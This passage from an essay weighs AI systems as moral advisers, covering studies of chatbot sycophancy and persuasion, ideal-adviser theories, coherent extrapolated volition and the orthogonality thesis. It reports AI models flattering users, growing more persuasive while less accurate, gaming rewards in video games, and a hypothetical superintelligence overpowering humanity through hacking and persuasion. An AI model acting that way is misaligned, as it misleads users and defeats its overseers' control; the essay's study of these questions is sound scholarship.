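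This result is disappointing, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong. Two or three weeks is too short to tell whether someone should have changed careers, and the right decision may make a person miserable for a month. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial compares two topics of conversation rather than advice with no advice. Participants reported their own behaviour, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies, which made up only 0.09% of the total. The trial does show that many people will act on a machine's recommendation after one short conversation, so it matters a great deal whether the recommendation is good.

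### Advice that flatters

A chatbot given only one side of a quarrel can easily reach a conclusion its user will like. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for models' tendency to agree with or flatter people too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had decided that the poster had. On average, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

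The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not. Afterwards, everybody rated on a seven-point scale how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

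| Experiment | Belief in being right, with flattery | Willingness to make amends, with flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, source varied | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

Making the reply warmer or more machine-like did not change these effects, and neither did telling people that it came from a human or an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

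Outsiders couldn't know who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more confident may have been right. But Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. The difference in their confidence must therefore have come from the chatbots, not the facts of their quarrels. We can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because there was no neutral group. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

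The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which is another case of the missing-premise problem. If Ruth tells a chatbot that her brother is being unreasonable about their father's care, and the chatbot accepts her account, it may reason correctly to the conclusion that she owes him nothing. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again. Some called them "objective" or "fair".

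This makes it hard to judge advice by asking people whether they like it. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *When AI Gives Advice*. Raters who had experience giving advice as teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches or human resources staff compared replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline, without being told who or what had written them. They ranked replies from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the most popular human replies on Reddit, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

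However, these were predictions about what would help, and nobody checked whether the people who had asked for help were better off. The raters also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better, even though GPT-5 was more capable on standard tests. They may have been responding partly to GPT-4o's manner, or GPT-4o may have been the better adviser. Two models and 50 requests can't establish a trend, and both models are far from superintelligent. But the comparison shows that a model can improve on tests of ability without experienced advisers thinking its advice has improved.

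## Would a perfectly informed adviser be right about what you should do?

Today's chatbots often have little information about the people they advise, and they tend to flatter them. Suppose Ruth could consult an adviser with neither fault, a version of herself who knew every relevant fact, could vividly imagine every life open to her and never reasoned badly. Philosophers call her an ideal adviser. Most of them invented her to explain what it is for something to be good for a person, not to help people make decisions. They proposed that something is good for a person because her ideal adviser would want it for her. If they are right, Ruth's ideal adviser can't be mistaken about what is good for Ruth.

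### How the theory developed

The simplest theory of this kind is that whatever Ruth wants is good for her. Bernard Williams gave a well-known counterexample in which a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is actually petrol.

Henry Sidgwick had described a better version in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). On this version, a person's good is what she would want overall if she accurately foresaw the results of everything she could do and fully imagined what they would be like. In 1979 Richard Brandt turned the idea into a kind of treatment he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person would repeatedly and vividly confront her desires with the relevant facts, and the desires that survived would be the rational ones. Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of such theories to the intuitions that a person's good depends on what moves her or could move her, and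 that it does not depend on motives that come from ignorance or error.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets out how each version responds to a problem with the one before:

1. *Something is good for Ruth if she wants it.* But she might want a drug without knowing what it will do to her in ten years.
2. *Something is good for Ruth if she would want it once she knew all about it.* But she might misunderstand the facts, or not know what the alternatives are like.
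3. *Something is good for Ruth if she would want it after experiencing every life open to her, with enough intelligence to understand them all and no errors of reasoning.* But that Ruth would be a very different person. If she had learned to love proving theorems, her wish to spend the weekend on one would tell us little about what is good for an accountant in Leeds.
4. *Something is good for Ruth if this improved Ruth, thinking about the actual Ruth's situation, would want her to want it.*

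Peter Railton gave the fourth version in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. "Lonnie-Plus", his fully informed self, would want him to want clear fluids instead, whether or not Lonnie-Plus was thirsty himself.

The philosopher Michael Smith used a squash match to show why we should take our ideal self's advice rather than copy what it would do. A man has just lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. His ideal self, being perfectly rational, would be calm and would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual man walked over, he would lose control and hit his opponent. He should leave the court at once, as his ideal self would advise, even though that self would have no need to leave.

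In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith used this kind of theory to explain what people have reason to do, not only what is good for them. He also required that everybody's fully rational desires agree. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he now thinks his argument for the theory leads to a dead end, but he hopes to reach a similar theory by thinking about what it is to be an agent.

### Why improve the adviser at all?

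David Enoch raised a simple objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a fresh battery makes the watch more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in replacing the battery. Similarly, if Ruth's good depends only on what she wants, there seems to be no reason not to go by what she wants now. Anyone who insists on better-informed desires seems to assume that there is already a right answer, which better information would help her find.

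Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies by imagining a test of which ice cream somebody likes best. We might ask her to rinse her mouth between flavours and taste them in different orders. We would do this to make sure that she was reacting to the ice cream rather than her toothpaste, not because we already knew which flavour was best. In the same way, information ensures that Ruth's desires are about what her options are really like.

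This is a good defence of giving the adviser facts and experience. It doesn't obviously justify changing what she cares about, for example by making her braver or more patient than Ruth.

Shemmer points out the adviser also needs some standard for turning her own desires into advice. She may have a trained palate and want expensive wine that Ruth wouldn't enjoy, so she has to make adjustments, and the theory gives no rule for making them. If she wanted a life of leisure for herself and hard work for Ruth, we would think she had a perverse wish to see Ruth suffer, not that hard work was good for Ruth. We can't solve this by requiring her to be benevolent, because a benevolent person wants what is good for others, and the theory was supposed to explain what that is.

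Shemmer's best repair is to count only advice the adviser could justify to Ruth, or to someone Ruth has good reason to trust. Suppose the adviser learns everything and then converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. She would like Ruth to convert too, but her wish doesn't count because she couldn't show that converting would be reasonable for Ruth. Shemmer thinks even this version fails, because it doesn't pick out what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

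### Why should Ruth listen?

Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that an ideal adviser's wishes for her may not. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

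Defenders have several replies. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that the adviser is so closely tied to the actual person's psychology that her advice can give only reasons connected with what moves that person. Rosati also thinks the theory leaves no proper room for asking what kind of person to be, because it identifies a person with her present motives. Beaulieu (1997) answers that personal ideals are among those motives, so the adviser can take them into account. Norlin notes that the argument applies only to full information. An adviser who knew everything Ruth was capable of knowing would have much more in common with her.

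Rosati's objection is plausible if the adviser is telling the tactless woman what would be good for her. But if the adviser is telling her how she ought to treat her friends, her indifference to the advice doesn't show that it is wrong, because her friends' feelings matter whether or not she cares about them.

### One mind and every life

Sobel defends improving the adviser, but he had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that no adviser could do what the theory requires. To compare Ruth's possible lives, the adviser has to know what each is like for the person living it. There seem to be two ways to find out, which *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the argument by the writer Gwern, calls the serial and amnesia models.

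On the serial model, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. But if she has already been a banker in London, she can't experience life in a remote religious community as someone who has never known anything else. On the amnesia model, she forgets each life before she starts the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. Each experience is authentic, but her verdicts may contradict each other. She might have loved the religious life while she lived it, but found it suffocating from the banker's point of view.

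Rosati makes a similar argument about character. Suppose someone could spend her life either attending closely to other people's feelings or cheerfully oblivious to them. Fully appreciating each life takes a different kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's explanation that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

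As Gwern reports, Stephen Campbell replied that the adviser could compare lives two at a time and add up points to get a rough ranking, much as people rank ice cream flavours without perfect precision. Anton Tupa denied that the adviser needs to adopt the viewpoint of a life to judge it. Gwern answers that the argument assumes an adviser who never makes mistakes, which no real system could be, whatever moral theory it followed.

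Allowing for mistakes makes the adviser more plausible, but it changes the theory. If the adviser can be wrong about what is good for Ruth, her opinion can't be what makes something good for Ruth. Ruth would still be lucky to have such an adviser, but would have to treat her as an expert and not as the final authority.

### Better off dead

Sobel also suggested that the improved self might despise the actual one and wish her dead. Someone who learned that she was about to lose most of her memory and intelligence might think death would be better. The improved self, who has far more knowledge and experience, could feel the same about becoming the actual one.

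Gwern dismisses this as treating the adviser too much like a human being. Railton's version of the theory offers a better reply, because it is based on what the adviser would want for Ruth as Ruth is. The adviser doesn't have to become an accountant, and Ruth isn't mourning a thousand lost loves. But this reply works only if the adviser makes the adjustment sympathetically, and as Shemmer argues, nothing in the theory guarantees that she will.

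*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* offers a principle that would avoid the problem: how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are living it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never lived it. If Ruth likes her life, the adviser's contempt for it doesn't matter. But most of the adviser's other opinions about Ruth's lives would then be irrelevant too. The principle also seems to recommend the pill that would make Ruth happy to count blades of grass, since she would value that life at 100 once she was living it.

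### Which adviser?

The theory assumes that there is one ideal Ruth to consult, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts. We can imagine a machine that stores its goals in one place, so that its designers could make it more intelligent without changing them. But people have conflicting wishes, habits and principles, and any procedure for making them consistent requires choosing which to keep.

Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns everyone who reads it into an egoist. Ruth thinks of herself as generous. An adviser who has read the novel will say that it opened her eyes, while one who hasn't may call it brainwashing. Having the adviser read everything doesn't solve the problem, because the order could matter. Reading the novel first might change how she reacts to every book after it.

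On this theory, there is no truth about Ruth's good until some procedure produces it, so we can't choose between procedures by asking which is most likely to find that truth. Ruth could choose the procedure that appeals to her now, but she may be torn between several, or she may like one that she would reject if she knew its result. Letting her ideal self choose would be circular, since we would first have to know which self was ideal. A self's approval of the procedure that produced it wouldn't settle this, because a brainwashed Ruth would approve of brainwashing.

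Carlsmith also thinks the theory makes people too passive. Suppose Ruth believes that she should do whatever she would choose with full information, and one day she gets full information. Her theory can't help her decide, because what she should do now depends on a choice she hasn't made yet. Sooner or later she has to choose without consulting a better version of herself. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend would be free to reject that self. In his view, our imaginary improved selves can give us advice, but each of us has to decide whose advice to take.

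The philosopher Alex Horne describes someone called Greenie who wants good health, interesting work and close relationships, but wants above all to protect the environment. A fully informed and consistent Greenie might be a marine biologist, a green investment banker or an eco-terrorist. The biologist and the banker could probably understand each other, but the terrorist would despise them both.

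We could prefer the ideal self who is most like the actual person. But Horne objects that we only started idealising because actual people are often mistaken, so being close to one is no qualification. Another possibility is to let the ideal selves vote. Suppose three equally well-informed Ruths rank her options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | London | Leeds | Philosophy |
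| Adviser B | Leeds | Philosophy | London |
| Adviser C | Philosophy | London | Leeds |

London beats Leeds, Leeds beats philosophy, and philosophy beats London, each by two votes to one. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because every option scores three. Horne thinks a clever enough voting rule could probably break such ties, but Ruth would have no way to work out the result and little motive to obey it.

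Horne proposes that the actual person should choose which ideal self to trust, much as voters choose a representative and then let her use her own judgement. It may seem odd to give the final say to the least informed person involved, but Horne answers that every candidate is fully informed and consistent, so none is a bad choice by that standard. The eco-terrorist also meets that standard, however. If Greenie chose the eco-terrorist, Horne's theory would give Greenie reason to blow up power stations, and we would need a separate moral premise to explain why she shouldn't.

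Defenders of idealisation can hope that the advisers would all agree if they thought for long enough. They can also point out that a little vagueness is harmless, since there are bald men even though nobody knows exactly where baldness begins. Perhaps no plausible ideal Ruth would want her to torture cats. If every plausible ideal Ruth gave her the same warning, she would be foolish to ignore it. The theory is least helpful when they disagree, as they are likely to do about difficult decisions.

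### Coherent extrapolated volition

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an all-powerful genie who will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles we give it, literally and forever. If we told it to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everybody. If we told it to satisfy as many desires as possible, it might rewire our brains to make us want only to lie on the ground. They think any moral theory devised so far would have terrible results if a superintelligence enforced it this way, and they recommend looking at theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

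Yudkowsky had already proposed something of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with someone who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who understood her would give her box B, which she would have asked for if she had known more. Yudkowsky suggested that the first superintelligence should do this for all of humanity. It would predict what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed.

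Yudkowsky named three difficulties. *Spread* is the machine's uncertainty about which of many conclusions we would reach. *Muddle* is contradiction among our extrapolated wishes. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to us as we are now. He wanted the machine to be cautious, and to hold back if our wishes were too uncertain or conflicted too much.

This caution is a sensible response to Horne's problem, but the machine would leave many of the hardest questions unanswered. People whose values differ now may still disagree after they have learned everything. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested simulating versions of a person that had developed along different paths and letting them bargain in a kind of parliament. Someone would still have to choose the members and the voting rules. Carlsmith's circle also returns, because Yudkowsky wanted the machine to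 extrapolate our wishes as we would wish it to.

Distance makes Rosati's objection more pressing. If we couldn't understand our extrapolated wishes even after a long explanation, we might have no more reason to welcome them than the chocolate-hater has to order the pie.

A good reply to Enoch is that we could use the proposal to find out what is worth doing, without claiming that our extrapolated wishes *make* it worth doing. Improving the people consulted would then make sense, just as putting a fresh battery in a watch does. But we would lose the guarantee that the proposal's result is right, because even people who knew far more than we do could all be wrong about what matters.

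### Taking an adviser's word for it

Suppose a machine's advice is usually right, though not right by definition. Ruth would be silly to insist on calculating her own dose of antibiotics. Few people object to deferring to experts on facts, but many philosophers are less comfortable deferring on moral questions.

Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking about the arguments, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Even if the friend is right and Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, Hills thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in your own words why something is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. If somebody offered Eleanor a leather coat, she would have to ask her friend whether it was wrong to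 accept it.

*Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* adds that a person can grasp why an act is wrong without properly understanding the moral quality involved, such as unfairness, as it appears in acts of that kind. Ruth might know that leaving for London would be unfair to her brother because she promised to share their father's care, but have a poor sense of what a fair division would be. On this view, people who understand both the reason and the moral quality don't need anyone else's word about what to do.

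Moral understanding is worth having, but Ruth's attempts to acquire it may harm other people. Suppose she judges correctly in 80% of moral decisions that affect others, and the machine does so in 95%. If she always relies on her own judgement, she will make about 15 more mistakes in every hundred decisions than if she always defers to the machine. Enoch defends moral deference on these grounds, using the example of a person who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later, while a friend usually sees the problem from the start. When the next war looks likely, the person should defer to his friend, because refusing would put other people at greater risk for the satisfaction of thinking for himself.

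Enoch seems right about deference when a lot is at stake for others and the adviser is more reliable. Deference needn't rule out understanding, since Eleanor could act on her friend's advice today and ask for the reasons tomorrow. The case for deferring is weaker when a decision mainly concerns Ruth's own life, particularly if some of her reasons depend on what she commits herself to, as Chang believes. Habitual deference is also dangerous, because if Ruth never exercises her own judgement, she will gradually become less able to notice when the machine is wrong.

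### Correct or merely convincing?

A machine that explained its advice would let Ruth check its reasons for herself. That would help with these problems only if she could tell good reasons from bad ones, and AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people may agree with an argument to be polite, but they are less likely to give money for that reason.

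Being persuasive doesn't require being right. Debating champions can argue well for whichever side they are assigned. In an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured how persuasive the models were and checked the factual accuracy of their claims. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

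The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that people should sometimes refuse to follow an argument even when they can't find anything wrong with it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he first published in 2013, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric theories about ancient history. They seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals when he read them, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he knew little about, a clever enough writer could convince him of almost anything, so finding an argument convincing was very weak evidence that it was right.

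Bayes' rule supports him, for the same reason that some evidence couldn't help the miners' rescuers. Suppose Ruth starts out 10% confident in a surprising claim, and she normally finds 80% of arguments for true claims convincing and 20% of arguments for false ones. She is four times as likely to be convinced if the claim is true, so a convincing argument should raise her confidence to about 31%. But if the argument comes from a machine that could convince her 99% of the time whether the claim was true or false, her confidence should stay at 10%.

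Alexander applies this policy mainly to subjects he doesn't know well and that are notorious for misleading arguments. If everyone applied it everywhere, nobody would learn that they were wrong. A slave owner in 1800 could have used it to ignore every argument for freeing his slaves. But the policy seems wise when a stranger's argument calls for something drastic and irreversible.

If Ruth can't judge the machine's arguments, she has to judge whether the machine is reliable. Its past advice would be good evidence if she could check it, but what happens after someone follows moral advice seldom shows whether the advice was correct. Training the machine on the opinions of moral philosophers might not help, because the training would reward arguments that philosophers found convincing, whether or not they were sound.

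Ruth could also ask the machine to argue for the opposite conclusion. If she found that equally convincing, she would know to give little weight to her reaction to the first argument. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a more formal version of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI debaters defended different answers to a question about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and they did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that their quotations were genuine. Two machines that disagree about how much Ruth owes her father have no text they can quote to prove each other wrong.

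## Would a superintelligence find out what is right and act on it?

If the question of how much Ruth owes her father has a right answer, and two machines answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. More intelligent machines might make fewer mistakes like this. But knowing the right answer wouldn't change what a machine did unless it also cared about that answer. Plenty of people know they should visit a sick parent and still don't go, and a superintelligence might likewise know what is right without wanting to do it.

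### Why better reasoners might agree

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the optimists' case before arguing against it. Much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. A superintelligence would know more and make fewer mistakes, and it could give a question the equivalent of millions of years of human thought. Bostrom has suggested that philosophy moves slowly because human brains are unsuited to it, and he compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

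In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares ethics with mathematics. If a human, a machine and an alien correctly prove the same theorem, they have the same result. She thinks that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and machines will end up with the same values. But mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, while philosophers accept Arrhenius's theorems in population ethics and still disagree about which of his conditions to give up. Further proofs seem unlikely to settle that disagreement.

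Over the last few centuries people have turned against slavery and accepted democracy and equal rights for women. Optimists can also take this as evidence that wiser and better-educated people tend towards the same moral views, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think the evidence is weak. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to lead towards them. Modern values may also have spread for reasons unconnected with their truth, such as the wealth of the countries that held them. For example, in 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church had a revelation that Mormons should give up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, but government pressure seems a better explanation for this than superior reasoning.

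### Why they might not

People who disagree about ethics today still agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, perhaps because they help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. But if they could design whole lives, the first might choose bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would think this a terrible waste.

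Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. If two people set out from the same spot in directions five degrees apart, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so we can't infer much from our present agreement about where a superintelligence's reflection would lead.

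Reasoning can also lead someone to a coherent set of false beliefs. A climber in thick fog who always walks uphill will reach the top of whichever hill she started on, and climbing faster only gets her there sooner. Similarly, if reasoning only makes a person's views fit together better, a superintelligence that began with bad values could end with a fully coherent set of bad values. Some moral realists answer that reasoning does more than this, because a good enough thinker can see that suffering is bad, much as we see that nothing can be red and green all over. But people have also felt certain of false moral claims, so we would need a way to tell such insight from strong prejudice.

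### The axiom of rational convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would end up with the same beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. They work at Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Mila institute in Quebec, but give this as their own opinion, not their employers'.

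Leibo and colleagues compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Replacing that axiom with another can give a different but consistent geometry, such as the geometry of a sphere. They suspect we can likewise drop the assumption of convergence and still have a workable approach to AI safety. Their paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a huge patchwork quilt than like getting a clearer view of something true.

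Their main evidence is that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Communities also disagree about what makes an argument good, since some rely on experiments and others on sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. People often can't tell which of their rules are essential to living together and which are arbitrary, because breaking either kind brings the same disapproval.

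This is a good reason to expect people to keep disagreeing, and to want courts and parliaments that can cope with disagreement. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because nobody has observed reasoners in the axiom's ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues also go too far when they refuse to assume convergence on any kind of question, including questions of fact. The ten miners are in one shaft or the other, whatever a community thinks about evidence. Elsewhere in the paper they allow that better information could settle some disagreements, which seems more sensible.

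Agreement among several superintelligences about what is right wouldn't prove much by itself. If they learned from the same data by the same methods, they might all make the same moral mistake.

### No truth to find, or an unwelcome one

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. If it is false, there may be no moral truth for a superintelligence to discover. On the simplest alternative, calling an outcome better just means that you prefer it, so the machine could only find out what different people want. On a more careful version, it means that you would prefer the outcome after ideal reflection. But ideal reflection may lead the same person to different preferences depending on how it is done, and different people are even more likely to end up disagreeing.

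Moorhouse and MacAskill think ethics has too many "free parameters" for everyone to arrive at the same view by luck. Even two people who agreed to maximise happiness would have to settle what happiness is, which physical systems can have it and which experiences contain the most. If there were twenty such questions, and the two had a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others, they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all twenty.

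If moral realism is true, convergence is more likely, but people might not welcome the result. The moral truth need not be close to what we already want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to seem weird or even alien to most of us. People might learn it and ignore it, or avoid learning it, much as we avoid a lecture about how much we should give to charity. This is more of a problem for people than for machines, since a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have comfortable habits to protect.

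It would also be hard for us to tell that a machine had found the moral truth. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests that a machine would have its own ethics if it could work out moral principles for itself, intended to act on them, and revised them when it found inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models don't meet this standard and compares the change needed to the one from Deep Blue to AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules written by people and an enormous amount of calculation. AlphaGo later found strategies in the board game Go that professional players went on to study. Those players could see that AlphaGo was winning, but we would have no similar score for checking a new moral principle produced by a machine.

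### Can reason tell us what to want?

If a superintelligence does find out what is right, whether this would change its behaviour depends on what reason can do, which philosophers have long disputed.

Hume thought that reason can tell us what is true and how to get what we want, but can't by itself make us want anything. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on your finger. Suppose Ruth gets home from the desert and has to decide whether to pay the driver who rescued her. On Hume's view, reasoning can lead her to pay only if paying would serve something she already cares about, such as her reputation, the driver's welfare or being an honest person.

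Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, states the problem for machines as a dilemma. Suppose a machine replaces its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. If it had a reason for the change, the old goal failed to meet some further standard, and meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing. Either way, it seems nobody can reason their way to a new final goal.

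Kant thought that reason does set ends. In his view, a rational agent has to act on principles that she could will everybody to follow. Someone who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it can't will this, because if everyone did the same, nobody would lend money on such promises. So Ruth should pay the driver whether or not she wants to, and recognising this can move her to do it. Kant meant this to apply to all rational beings, so it would apply to a rational machine too.

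If Kant was right and a superintelligence has to be rational in his sense, it would be moral. But Allan Gibbard has objected that we can imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. To answer him, a Kantian has to show that Caligula's aims contradict each other, and philosophers still dispute whether they do.

### The orthogonality thesis

The modern debate usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in 2012. He argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so intelligence and goals are like the two axes of a graph, and an agent could in principle be at any point on it. His famous example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything into paperclips, including us.

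The thesis resembles Hume's view, but Bostrom argued that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. For example, moral knowledge might motivate a machine to some degree, but the machine might also have a stronger desire that overrides it.

Armstrong thinks the original claim is false if taken literally, so he defends a more careful version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. A machine that wanted above all to be less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a machine couldn't function if it needed five planets' worth of material just to write down its goal. Armstrong excludes such cases and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal.

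In his best argument, he considers what someone must believe to deny this. Suppose a powerful being threatens to destroy a human society unless the society designs an efficient machine with a particular goal, and gives it a million years and huge resources. Anyone who thinks the goal is incompatible with intelligence must think that the society would fail, and that the society itself couldn't pursue the goal however hard it tried. For a goal like making paperclips, this is very hard to believe.

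Armstrong also mentions brilliant scientists with terrible values, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who supported the Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. These examples are less convincing, because the difference between Ishii and an average person is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a superintelligence.

Showing that an intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the bare possibility and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. This criticism is fair. The orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence would *have* to be moral, but we can't say how likely bad goals are without knowing how people will train real machines.

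### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The standard argument has two premises:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise needs *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving any given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid. If the meaning stays the same, they think at least one premise is false, so the argument is still unsound.

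However, losing control may not require general intelligence in their sense. The philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine might overpower humanity just by being better than us in a few strategically important areas. A machine that was superb at hacking, persuasion and planning could do this without evaluating whether its goal was sensible.

Dung also replies more directly that even if a superintelligence could reconsider its goals at least as well as people can, this ability would not give it a motive to change them. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it will notice that giving up this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, which is a reason to keep it, so it might reason about ethics better than anyone and still go on making paperclips.

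### Learning ethics along with everything else

Railton, who invented Lonnie and the glass of milk, has suggested that moral abilities may be hard to separate from intelligence. Dung reports that Railton pointed in 2020 to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. Learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to the moral features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, a machine that became very good at solving problems would normally acquire some moral sensitivity, and removing that sensitivity would damage its other abilities.

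Railton's claim is about what is likely, so it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis about what is possible. Dung replies, as before, that moral skill doesn't bring moral motivation with it. This reply seems too quick, because Railton meant *responsiveness* to moral features, and someone who notices that a child is drowning and keeps walking shows little of it. If Railton is right about how such abilities develop, the motivation might come with them. But the evidence concerns human beings, whose abilities develop together in one kind of brain and in the company of other people, so it may not apply to machines.

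An obvious objection to Dung is that people change their final goals all the time. Scrooge wants money at the start of *A Christmas Carol* and cares about other people by the end. Dung's first answer is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This isn't very plausible, since hunger strikers have starved to death for a cause. His second answer is that machines may be different from us, for which he has some evidence.

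Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward and learns to maximize it. The reward can be for almost anything, however silly. Some programs trained on video games have gone round in circles endlessly because this earned points, pursuing a meaningless aim with great skill instead of playing the game as intended. Dung admits that we don't know whether the same would be true of a superintelligence, whose abilities would be much wider. It is also uncertain whether a program comes to *want* its reward or just develops habits that happened to earn it.

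### Could a machine learn to be good by being coherent?

Petersen uses several of Bostrom's own assumptions to argue that a superintelligence might well be ethical. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most goals are too complicated to program in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is.
2. It would do this by looking for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
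3. To be coherent, it has to cooperate with its own future selves.
4. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that inherit its goals.
5. There is also no sharp line between its goals and those of the people who made it, or between theirs and everybody else's.
6. So it would form its goal by making everybody's goals cohere, which is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

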